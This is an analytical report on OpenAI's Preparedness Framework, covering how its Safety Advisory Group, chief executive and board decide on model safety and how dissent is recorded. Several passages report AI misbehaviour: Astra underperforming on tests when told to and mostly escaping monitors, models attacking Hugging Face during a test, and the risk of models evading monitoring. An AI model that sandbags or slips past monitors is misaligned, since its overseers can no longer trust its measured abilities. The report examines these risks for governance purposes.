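# How dissent about model safety reaches OpenAI's leadership and board

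## Who decides whether an OpenAI model is safe enough

OpenAI uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework to judge whether its most capable AI models are safe enough to develop and release. It first published the policy in December 2023 and issued a second version in April 2025. The policy covers only what the company calls severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Other safety work at the company covers lesser harms.

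An internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) studies the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, then decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. Anyone at OpenAI who thinks a model is not safe enough has to get that view to the SAG, the decision-maker or the board, and how hard that is depends a good deal on the person's position in the company.

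### The advisers, the decider and the board

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, describes the SAG as a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses the narrower phrase "internal safety leaders". The difference matters a little because a group that includes product or research executives would presumably argue differently from one made up of safety staff. Members serve one-year terms, which Leadership can renew, and a SAG Chair makes any final decisions the group needs.

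The SAG only advises on whether to release a model, but it makes some other decisions itself. It approves the threat models (written accounts of how a given capability could lead to mass harm) and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

OpenAI defines "Leadership" as one person, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person appoints the SAG's members and its Chair, provides the resources for the safeguards, and makes every final decision, with or without the SAG's participation. Leadership may also accept residual risk, the risk of severe harm that remains once the safeguards are in place.

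The board sits above Leadership, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions and can request reports. The board can also reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework does not require the SSC or the board to approve a release before it happens.

### What counts as High and Critical

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A capability is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

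| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | Finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a high-level goal alone |
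| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months |

A High model needs adequate safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A Critical model also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In all three categories, the guideline for a Critical model is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

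A decision under the framework determines which threshold a model has reached, whether its safeguards suffice, and whether the company may release it or, at the Critical threshold, continue developing it. The definitions leave plenty of room for honest disagreement about, for example, how much help to a novice is "meaningful" or how many critical systems are "many." Test scores alone cannot settle these questions, so someone has to decide them.

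### One release, step by step

Suppose OpenAI has a new model that is unusually good at programming and wants to offer it in ChatGPT. The framework applies to this model because it covers every frontier model that the company plans to deploy externally. It would also cover an AI agent for internal use if the agent substantially advanced the frontier of capability.

Staff begin with what OpenAI calls Scalable Evaluations, automated tests whose scores serve as proxies for a dangerous capability. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have that capability. Testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker would, using its highest settings, the best supporting software available and, where necessary, a variant that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what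 the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of a finished model.

The scores go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect their interpretation. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which might mean experts trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, a laboratory study or an assessment by an outside organisation. OpenAI wants the finding to rest on all the evidence, including the soundness of the tests, so two careful members could reach different conclusions from the same report.

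If the group finds that the model has reached High in cybersecurity, the model needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. Staff may have already started on the safeguards if the result looked likely. The report lists the ways this release could lead to severe harm and the measures meant to prevent each one. It also gives evidence on how well those measures work, assesses the remaining risk and notes the limits of the information. The danger may come from a malicious user who gets the model to produce an attack tool, or from the model acting against its operators' intentions. Typical defences against malicious users are training the model to refuse, monitoring for misuse and giving access only to people the company trusts.

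With both reports in hand, and taking account of the risk that other companies' models already create, the SAG can:

- find that it is confident in the safeguards and recommend release;
- ask for more testing of the safeguards;
- find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones, or different conditions of release.

This list doesn't include a recommendation against release, though a finding of insufficiency comes close to one, and nothing in the framework forbids the SAG from recommending a delay. OpenAI also asks the group to make its further recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating the risk, which mildly favours release with conditions.

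The recommendation goes to Leadership with the reasons for it, and Leadership approves or rejects it. The SSC can then review the decision and the board can reverse it; if neither acts, it stands. GPT-5.4 Thinking, from March 2026, is an example of a model at this level. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, describes it as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity.

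OpenAI may also relax its own requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Each of these conditions calls for judgement, probably under commercial pressure, and safety staff and product staff could easily disagree.

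The earlier version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had four risk levels, from low to critical, and a scorecard that showed each risk before and after safeguards. It allowed OpenAI to release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards. It also made the Preparedness team responsible for the evaluations and for a monthly report to the SAG, Leadership and the board. OpenAI left this team out of the 2025 text.

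### Three kinds of disagreement

People with very different standing can object along this route. The examples here are invented.

A member of the SAG may disagree with the rest of the group. A biologist, for example, might think that the automated tests understate how much a model would help a novice make a pathogen, and want a laboratory study before anyone rules out High. If her colleagues think the scores are low enough, the group may make its recommendation without the study, and the chief executive may or may not hear that she disagreed.

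The SAG as a whole may disagree with Leadership. For example, it might find the safeguards against hacking too weak for a general release and recommend starting with a small set of vetted customers. The chief executive, with a competitor's launch a week away, might approve the general release anyway and accept the residual risk. The objection would have reached the person who decides, but it might not reach the board, and the board might not act on it if it did.

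An employee outside the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has no part in its recommendation, but may disagree with the outcome or know something the SAG never saw. For example, an engineer who built a monitoring tool might learn after the decision that the Safeguards Report credits it with a detection rate it never reached in his own tests. Under the 2025 framework, he can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. If he suspects a violation or thinks the company is implementing the framework badly, OpenAI directs him to its Raising Concerns Policy, which sets out how staff report such concerns.

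### Which version is in force

The April 2025 text still appears to be in force, although OpenAI has announced plans to change it and the company's models have advanced beyond part of it.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no model at the Critical level and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached it. Readers could fairly rely on that statement, though it was slightly weaker than a promise. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

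OpenAI announced a change on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it needed an approach that extended beyond the current framework because of Astra and a July incident in which its models, during a test, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. It gave no date and did not discuss who would advise, who would decide or who could reverse a decision. Constantin (2026) called this a rewrite, a stronger word than "evolve", in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, a report for the news site The Next Web.

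Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first model to receive that designation, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release under the framework. The words "Preparedness Framework" in the post link to the announcement of the April 2025 version, which is decent evidence that the company was applying that version. OpenAI had not published the update it had expected to make beforehand.

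The example safeguards and required security controls in the 2025 framework are for High. For Critical, the framework has only an instruction to halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and controls. It doesn't explain what form the specification should take or who must approve it. OpenAI did describe the protections it had built for Astra, and may regard that description as enough. But whoever judged those protections had no Critical standard in the framework to judge them against, and an employee who thought they were too weak had no such standard to cite.

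No new version of the Preparedness Framework had appeared publicly by late November 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (training by reward). It said it was working on a framework to codify such practices, which could be the revised Preparedness Framework or a separate document. Posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include an updated Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework.

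A later post, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG reviews every deployment in scope, so "may" looks like a weaker requirement. But it could equally reflect the wider reach of the new reviews, which include research work that the 2025 framework often did not cover, and the wording alone is weak evidence for either reading.

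OpenAI also has a similarly named *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach when announcing the new document. OpenAI refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for details of who governs deployment, including the roles of the SAG, Leadership and the board. The new document adds a written justification of why a model's risks are acceptable, which is informed by the SAG's recommendations.

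It is less clear who now prepares the evidence that the SAG reads. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The division of the work is not in dispute, as Constantin noted in an update, only whether it amounts to closing the team. OpenAI did not specify in its 2025 framework who compiles the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report.

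Any revision to the framework should go through the ordinary procedure. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, Leadership decides, and the board can still reverse the decision. A SAG member who thought a draft weakened the group would have to make that case to the group first, and the chief executive would make the final decision unless the board intervened.

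## How the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreement among its members

Members of the SAG may disagree about a model, but the group sends the chief executive one recommendation. In both versions of the framework, OpenAI wrote that the group provides "a diversity of perspectives" and that the SAG Chair makes "any final decisions needed for the SAG". Neither version specifies a vote, a quorum, the number of members or a procedure for when members can't agree. The SAG may well have working rules that OpenAI hasn't published.

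The word "needed" can be read two ways. The members may talk until they agree, with the Chair stepping in only if they fail, or the Chair may listen to everyone and then decide every time. In the 2023 framework, OpenAI wrote that the Chair "synthesizes" the final recommendation, which sounds more like drafting a shared position than choosing a side. But in one of that document's two worked scenarios, the Chair alone "accepts the evidence" for a higher risk level, while in the other the whole group agrees. Nobody dissents in either scenario, so they show little about how the group would handle a split. OpenAI dropped both the scenarios and the word "synthesizes" in 2025. Under either reading, the Chair decides if the group stays divided.

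### A group split four to three

In a hypothetical case, suppose the SAG has seven members and has to judge whether a new model has reached High in cybersecurity. The automated test scores fall just short of the indicative thresholds. Four members accept the scores and put the model below High. The other three think the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability, because one of them has seen it use better supporting software to break into a practice network that it had failed to break into a week before.

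When the scores fall short, the SAG "may" conclude that the model is below High, but it doesn't have to.

If the Chair is among the four, the group finds that the model has not reached High and recommends no further action. OpenAI then doesn't need to show High-standard safeguards against misuse before releasing the model, or safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale inside the company. The chief executive receives the same finding a unanimous group would have sent, unless someone mentions the split.

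If the Chair is one of the three who think the model is High, the Chair can make that finding even if the other four disagree, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. The published text doesn't require the Chair to follow the majority. Some Chairs would defer anyway, because their four colleagues had made them doubt their own judgment or because they would need those colleagues' cooperation next month. But a Chair who held firm would reach the opposite finding from a Chair who sided with the majority, on the same evidence and with the same seven opinions.

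Either Chair could instead ask for a deep dive. That suits this split because the two sides disagree about how well the model performs with better software, which can be measured. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, running additional evaluations between its August warning and its September designation of the model as Critical. OpenAI then wrote that "we now believe" the model meets the threshold, which doesn't show whether the finding was unanimous or very close.

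The three members could also cite OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which says the company has, out of caution, treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. A Chair who applied that standard would ask whether the group could rule out High, which is hard to do while three informed members have a specific reason for doubt. But the precedent has limited weight, because OpenAI described it as an example of past practice in a document about its legal obligations, and the 2025 Preparedness Framework has no such rule. A Chair in the majority could also reply that the tests had ruled out High.

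### When the safeguards are in dispute

If the group finds that the model is High, its members may disagree again over the safeguards. The group can find them sufficient, insufficient or in need of more testing, but OpenAI didn't include a finding that members are divided.

The wording helps the minority somewhat. To recommend release, the SAG has to find that it is "confident" in the safeguards, and if three of seven members had doubts, they could fairly argue that the group is not confident. However, the Chair also decides how much doubt is compatible with confidence.

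A request for further evaluation is the closest the group can come to reporting a split, and it can likewise hold back a recommendation to release. It works well when members disagree about a fact, such as how often a monitoring tool catches an attack, but badly when they agree on the facts and disagree about how much risk is tolerable. If all seven accept that the tool misses one attack in fifty, and four find that tolerable, another month of testing probably won't change anyone's mind. Meanwhile, the chief executive will have heard that the evidence is incomplete, when the members actually disagree about how to weigh it.

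The members might also settle on a limited release. If four would release the model to everyone and three would hold it back, all seven may be able to accept access for vetted customers only. OpenAI encourages such compromises by asking for targeted and non-disruptive recommendations, and in 2023 it went further by calling a pause in development or release the "last resort (but potentially necessary)". A compromise could be a good outcome, but the chief executive can't tell from the recommendation alone whether the members preferred a limited release or only agreed to accept it.

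### What the group settles by itself

The SAG decides a few matters itself, including unclear cases of coverage, the threat models and the timing of deep dives on models that may be near Critical. These decisions do not appear to go beyond the group, and because the Chair has the final say within it, one person can make them.

These decisions come early, and a member who loses one may not get a second chance. For example, a biologist might think that an approved threat model omits a realistic route to a weapon. Months later, the test results could contain nothing about that route, and she would have to argue from general knowledge against colleagues who have test data.

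Whether the framework covers a model can matter even more, since a model outside it needs neither a Capabilities Report nor a Safeguards Report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report and explained that it was "not a frontier model", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI was explaining the lack of a public report, but the 2025 framework, published the day after the release, covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, so the same label could also exempt a model from SAG review. It isn't public who decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, or whether anyone in the SAG objected.

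### Who picks the Chair

In the seven-member example, the finding depended on who was Chair. Leadership appoints both the Chair and the members, and can renew the members' one-year terms. OpenAI expects the role of Chair to rotate.

In 2023 OpenAI said that Leadership would consult the board on appointments to the Safety Advisory Group. It omitted this commitment in 2025, though it may still consult the board. OpenAI had presented the consultation as normal for important roles, and it gave the board no veto. Still, directors would have learned who was advising on catastrophic risk, and could have asked about any gaps in the group's expertise, such as a lack of virologists.

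A member who objects often therefore depends for reappointment on the same executive whose launches those objections have delayed. Neither version of the framework includes a safeguard against that, or any rule about removing a member before the term ends. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has dropped anyone for dissenting, but outsiders don't know who the members are, so they would struggle to notice if it had. But the arrangement also has advantages, because a chief executive is more likely to listen to a Chair he or she chose, and yearly terms keep one set of blind spots from becoming permanent.

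Sandhini Agarwal appears to be the only member OpenAI has publicly identified. She had been at the company for five years when Obsolete reported in April 2025 that she was Chair. A spokesperson told the publication that the group had been working under her for two months, and described her as making "all of the evaluation calls" about which mitigations were necessary. That is weak evidence that the Chair routinely makes the decisions, because the phrase is loose and may not be meant literally.

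A one-year term that began around February 2025 would have ended around February 2026. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a successor or a renewal since then. It has called the group "cross-functional" since 2023, including in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments. In that update, it said the group evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigation strategies (OpenAI, 2025). The word "cross-functional" suggests that the members come from different parts of the company, but doesn't specify which parts, how many members there are, or how many of them work on safety.

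### Where contrary evidence comes from

A member who disagrees with the group needs evidence, and usually depends on other staff to produce it. When the Preparedness team proposed a change to the 2023 framework, it had to summarise the evidence for and against the change. The 2025 framework leaves it to the people who write the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports to point out weaknesses in their own reports.

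The reorganisation of July 2026 changed who those people are. The Financial Times reported that it closed the Preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. Either way, a dissenting member of the SAG now has to look to a separate research lead for each subject, all under Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin concluded that "no single team now holds the whole picture", and that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

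OpenAI had begun to spread this work out well before then. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams already shared it. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had just stepped down as head of Preparedness, a post he took over after OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry in July 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI gave the job to Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher from Anthropic (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). When OpenAI denied the Financial Times account six months later, its quoted statement named Jain but not Scandinaro. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Johannes Heidecke, a safety leader, had also recently left, along with the company's ethics chief and chief futurist.

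The new structure might produce better evidence within each subject, since specialists who work closely with a model's cyber abilities may notice things a central team would miss. Risks that cross subjects look harder to catch. OpenAI warned in the 2025 framework that a model with High cyber capability that could also act alone for long periods might get around the company's monitoring, which would weaken the company's ability to track every other risk. The cybersecurity lead would see part of that danger, but it is not obvious who would see the rest.

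The shared manager can also make it harder to bring dissent to the SAG. If the biology lead thought the tests understated a model's abilities and the head of safety disagreed, the lead would have to take the evidence to the SAG over a manager's objection or find a member willing to ask for it. Under the 2023 framework, the board would also have received such a result in the Preparedness team's monthly report.

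Some staff may also have become warier of speaking up. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter to the SAG and the SSC among others, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that employees had been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly. OpenAI had dismissed all three the week before, and they feared that the dismissals had scared their former colleagues out of doing so. Their jobs had included alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. A SAG member who doubted a Safeguards Report would want that kind of work. The letter gives one side of a disputed dismissal, and the three had already left the workplace whose mood they described. If they are even partly right, though, some inconvenient results will never reach the SAG, and its members will not know which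 ones.

Under the 2025 framework, the SAG may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, which then becomes part of the analysis the group considers. The experts have no vote, and the SAG doesn't have to consult them when it is divided. The option belongs to the group, so three members who wanted a second opinion would presumably need the Chair to agree. OpenAI promised more in 2023, when it said that independent auditors would check its evaluations on a schedule set by the SAG or at the request of Leadership or the board. It now brings in outside testers when it judges that a release warrants them and suitable ones are available.

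OpenAI gained a newer source of outside evidence in November 2026, when it signed agreements with four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to place assessors inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment evaluations. Findings from this work could strengthen a minority's case that the safeguards against a misbehaving model are too weak, but they would be much less useful to a member who thinks a model could help a novice make a pathogen.

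The assessors also work under restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer with private doubts about a test result would probably hesitate to approach them. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

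### One Chair or seven votes

There are good reasons to let one person decide. The 2025 framework includes a fast track for risks that develop suddenly, in which the SAG handles a report urgently and the Chair works directly with Leadership on an immediate response. Waiting for a quorum could delay that response. Responsibility is also clearer, because the Chair can't blame a bad recommendation on the majority. And the Chair can give more weight to the member who knows most. If the question is about pathogens and the group has one virologist, counting her as one voice in seven would give her expertise too little weight.

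The classic argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If seven people each have a 70 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a Chair who ignored the other six. But SAG members work for the same company and read the same reports, so their errors are surely not independent, and the advantage of a vote would be smaller. If a flawed test misled all seven in the same way, voting wouldn't help.

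A bare majority vote also gives the two possible mistakes equal weight. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a High model without safeguards would do ten times as much harm as adding safeguards to a model that didn't need them. The safeguards would then be worth adding whenever the chance that the model was High exceeded one in eleven. If three informed members out of seven called it High, the chance would probably be well above that, but the vote would still be "below High", and so would the decision of a Chair who sided with the majority.

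In such a case, the chief executive most needs to know how the members split. A report that the group voted four to three for "below High", and that the three doubt the testing, is a reason to order another study, while a report of only "below High" is a reason to go ahead. Holding a vote but reporting only the winning side would lose that information, just as a Chair who didn't mention the disagreement would. OpenAI could keep a Chair who decides and still ask the Chair to send the count and the minority's reasons with the recommendation. It might be wise to leave out the names, since the chief executive also decides which members serve another year.

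## Whether minority views are recorded

Neither version of the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to recording the view of a SAG member who disagrees with the group, though neither rules it out. Both contain commitments about documentation, some of which would put awkward material on file, but these cover reports, decisions and the reasons for decisions. In the seven-member example, OpenAI could keep all of these commitments without any document showing that three members thought the model was High.

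### The 2023 promises

In 2023 OpenAI said that the framework, reports and decisions would be "documented and visible" to the board and to people inside the company. It allowed for redactions because it restricts some research to the staff working on it. The promise also covered any audit trails from outside audits, from safety drills and from the access OpenAI gave to external researchers.

The requirement gave broad access to the documents but was vague about what they had to contain. A one-line entry rating a model's risk after safeguards as medium would have documented a decision without recording any disagreement.

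Once the SAG had assessed a case, the Chair had to forward it to Leadership with a draft of possible next steps and a written rationale for them, and share it with the board and the Preparedness team. OpenAI didn't ask the Chair to record whether other SAG members would have proposed something else, though a conscientious Chair might well have done so.

OpenAI required counter-evidence only for proposals to change the framework, which had to include a summary of the evidence for and against the change. A finding that a particular model fell below High could be presented without any counter-evidence. The team proposing a change also wrote both sides of the summary, rather than having an opponent write the case against it. OpenAI dropped the requirement in 2025.

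### The 2025 promises

The main promise in the 2025 framework is a single sentence, in which OpenAI says it will "document relevant reports made to the SAG and of SAG's decision and reasoning". A word seems to be missing, so there is reason not to read too much into the exact phrasing. Including reasoning is an improvement on the 2023 documentation clause, which covered only reports and decisions. OpenAI doesn't specify who keeps the record, who checks it or how long the company must keep it.

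The reports can contain a lot that supports a minority view, because OpenAI asks for "noteworthy observations" in the Capabilities Report and "notable limitations" in the Safeguards Report. For example, if a tester saw the model do much better with different software, that observation belongs in the Capabilities Report. But the reports' authors judge what is noteworthy, and they finish writing before the group considers the case, so the reports can't include objections that members form by reading them.

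A member who expects to lose could try to get around this. The SAG is responsible for reviewing the reports and "all other relevant materials", so she could write up her objection as a short paper and send it to the group before it decides. She could then argue that her paper was a relevant report made to the SAG, and that OpenAI had to document it. That's a fair reading, though the Chair would presumably make the final decision on what counts as relevant. An outside expert's opinion would have a stronger claim to being documented, since it already counts as part of the group's analysis.

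The SAG's recommendation goes to Leadership with next steps, a rationale and "any applicable risks". A Chair could list the minority's worry among the risks without mentioning the minority, for example by writing that the testers may not have brought out the model's full ability. The chief executive would probably read that as ordinary caution unless the Chair added that three members believed it had actually happened.

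Dissent within the SAG can be recorded only if the group makes a decision. OpenAI may have allowed some determinations to skip the group with the words "may be reviewed" in November 2026. For any that do, there would be no group reasoning to document and no decision for members to dissent from.

### Four things a record could hold

Recording dissent can mean any of four things. OpenAI has published enough about Astra to illustrate two of them.

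OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results that point away from the Critical finding as well as results that support it. In one of the tests behind the finding, Astra built a working attack on the official release of a widely used, hardened browser in 41 hours in all, without expert guidance. The card also includes results from Irregular, an outside security lab, which saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra solved none of the seven challenges that Irregular classes as "Elite".

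OpenAI told Astra to underperform on tests and hide it, and the company's monitors mostly missed it. If the model ever tried this covertly, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Any low score that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads could therefore understate what a model can do.

Recording a split means noting that the members disagreed, with or without a count of each side. A signed dissent also gives the dissenting member's name and reasons.

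A reader cannot tell from the evidence on file, however much there is, whether the group's members disagreed. Every member might have read Irregular's results and still agreed on Critical because of the browser attack. Members can also disagree about how much risk to tolerate, even with no contrary evidence on file.

In the table, "yes" means that OpenAI calls for the item, and "optional" means that it may include the item but hasn't promised to.

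| Document | Contrary evidence | Stated uncertainty | Fact of a split | Signed dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: reports and decisions | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| 2023: Chair's case to Leadership | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| 2023: proposal to change the framework | Yes | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| 2025: Capabilities Report | Yes, if it should affect how the SAG interprets the scores | Yes, on the same condition | Written too early | Written too early |
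| 2025: Safeguards Report | Only if it amounts to a notable limitation | Yes, if notable | Written too early | Written too early |
| 2025: SAG's decision and reasoning | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| 2025: recommendation to Leadership | Optional | Yes, if it amounts to an applicable risk | Optional | Optional |
| 2025: summary for employees | Only through the test results | Optional | Optional | Optional |

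### Does "reasoning" already include dissent?

Someone at OpenAI could argue that the company needs no new rule, because its duty to document reasoning already covers dissent. Applied to the seven-member example, the argument would go like this:

1. OpenAI must document the SAG's reasoning.
2. The SAG's reasoning consists of everything its members argued on the way to the decision.
3. Three members argued that the testers had missed some of the model's ability.
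4. So OpenAI must document what those three argued.

The conclusion follows if the second premise is true, but it probably isn't. "Reasoning" can mean a discussion or a justification. OpenAI pairs the word with "decision" and attributes both to the group, which suggests it means the SAG's reasons for its decision. Those reasons can be complete without including the losing arguments. "The scores fell below the indicative thresholds, and the testers used the best software they had" would explain the finding in the example without revealing that three of the seven members rejected it.

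Some courts give reasons for their decisions without publishing minority views. Judges at the Court of Justice of the European Union must state the reasons for each judgment and keep their deliberations secret. They issue a single judgment and publish no dissents.

A better version of the argument is that good reasoning deals with serious objections, so a record that leaves out the main objection is a poor record of the reasoning. A careful Chair who accepted this would write that the group had considered whether the testers missed something and thought it unlikely. But that record wouldn't show who, if anyone, held the objection. A later reader couldn't tell whether three members still believed it when the meeting ended, or whether the Chair had raised it for completeness and everyone had dismissed it. The Chair would also choose the wording, and people seldom put an argument they have just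 rejected as well as its supporters would.

The public is even less likely to learn of a dissent. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning and any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". That wording, almost by definition, excludes arguments against deployment that were rejected.

### Whether the SAG keeps minutes

The framework's omission of minutes also doesn't show that the SAG keeps none. The framework doesn't give the number of members either. A policy document of about twenty pages would leave out most of a committee's habits, so the omission is very weak evidence either way. OpenAI clearly keeps fuller documents than it publishes, since it describes the safeguards section of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report with further details it considers unsuitable for release.

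A committee of company leaders would ordinarily keep minutes. Even without them, members would leave traces of a disagreement in emails, chat messages and comments on drafts, but nobody would have selected these for the chief executive or a later SAG to read. If the group does record dissent in its minutes, the framework doesn't require it, so a new Chair could end the practice and a member whose objection was left out would have no rule to cite.

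The system cards on OpenAI's deployment safety site don't show whether minority views are recorded. For Astra, OpenAI wrote "we determined" that the model reaches Critical, and said that the internal report informed the SAG's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI wrote "we are treating" the models as High, and it used the same words for the updated versions in August. None of these statements includes a vote or mentions disagreement, so readers can't tell from them whether the decisions were unanimous.

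### What an employee can ask for

Employees appear to have lost some access between the two versions of the framework. Under the 2023 version, staff could see the reports and decisions, with redactions, without asking. Since 2025 they have had to request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation on capability levels and safeguards. OpenAI didn't include this difference in its list of changes.

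The summary covers what the SAG recommended but not necessarily why, although OpenAI has to document the reasoning. It also doesn't have to include Leadership's decision, which an employee can partly work out from whether the model ships. OpenAI sets no deadline for the summary, doesn't say who writes it, and offers no appeal to anyone whose request is refused.

An employee who doubts the SAG's judgment might most want to know whether its members were split. An engineer who thinks a model is High might ask for the summary and learn that the SAG rated it below High, with matching scores. She would probably conclude that the whole group disagreed with her. If she knew that three of the seven members shared her view, she might press the point.

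Having to ask also deters staff, because whoever handles a request about one model in the week before its launch can guess that the person asking has doubts. However, the 2023 arrangement may have given staff less than it seems to offer, because OpenAI could redact research that it had restricted to certain teams. A short, clear summary can be more useful than a long report with the important parts redacted.

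### Should OpenAI record dissent?

SAG findings continue to affect later models, which is the main reason to record how close each finding was. Under the 2025 framework, if a model is below High, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for the versions it fine-tunes or compresses from that model, unless there is reason to believe their capability has risen significantly. A four-to-three finding of "below High" could therefore exempt a whole family of later models from additional safety measures.

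Staff also reuse safeguards from one release to the next, and OpenAI expects that most deployments may need few new ones. If a member doubts a monitoring tool, that doubt may matter to later releases that rely on the tool, and the member may have left the group by then. If the dissent were written down, new members could read it and know what to check.

Recording dissents would also build up a track record. If a safeguard fails, the dissents on file show who expected it to fail and why, and Leadership could give that person's views more weight next time, or make them Chair. A full file also includes false alarms, so a member who objects to every release wouldn't look prescient just for having foreseen every failure. Someone who objected to twenty releases, one of which went wrong, has a much worse record than someone who objected to two and was right about one. Without the file, colleagues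 will mostly remember the objection that proved right. Severe harm is hopefully too rare to build a record on, but smaller predictions, such as whether better software will push a model over a threshold, prove right or wrong within months.

However, members may speak less freely if they think someone will read their words in two years. A biologist who would otherwise voice unease she can't yet explain might keep quiet if the remark went on file under her name, especially since the chief executive decides whether she serves another term. OpenAI could address much of this concern by not recording the discussion and keeping only what a dissenter chooses to submit afterwards.

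The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee publicly names its dissenters, and members still dissent. But a full term for a Fed governor lasts fourteen years, while a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) serves a one-year term, so the Fed's experience offers only mild reassurance that SAG members would dissent if named. Leaving out names gives dissenters limited protection. If the group has only one virologist, for example, everyone will know who wrote an objection about viruses.

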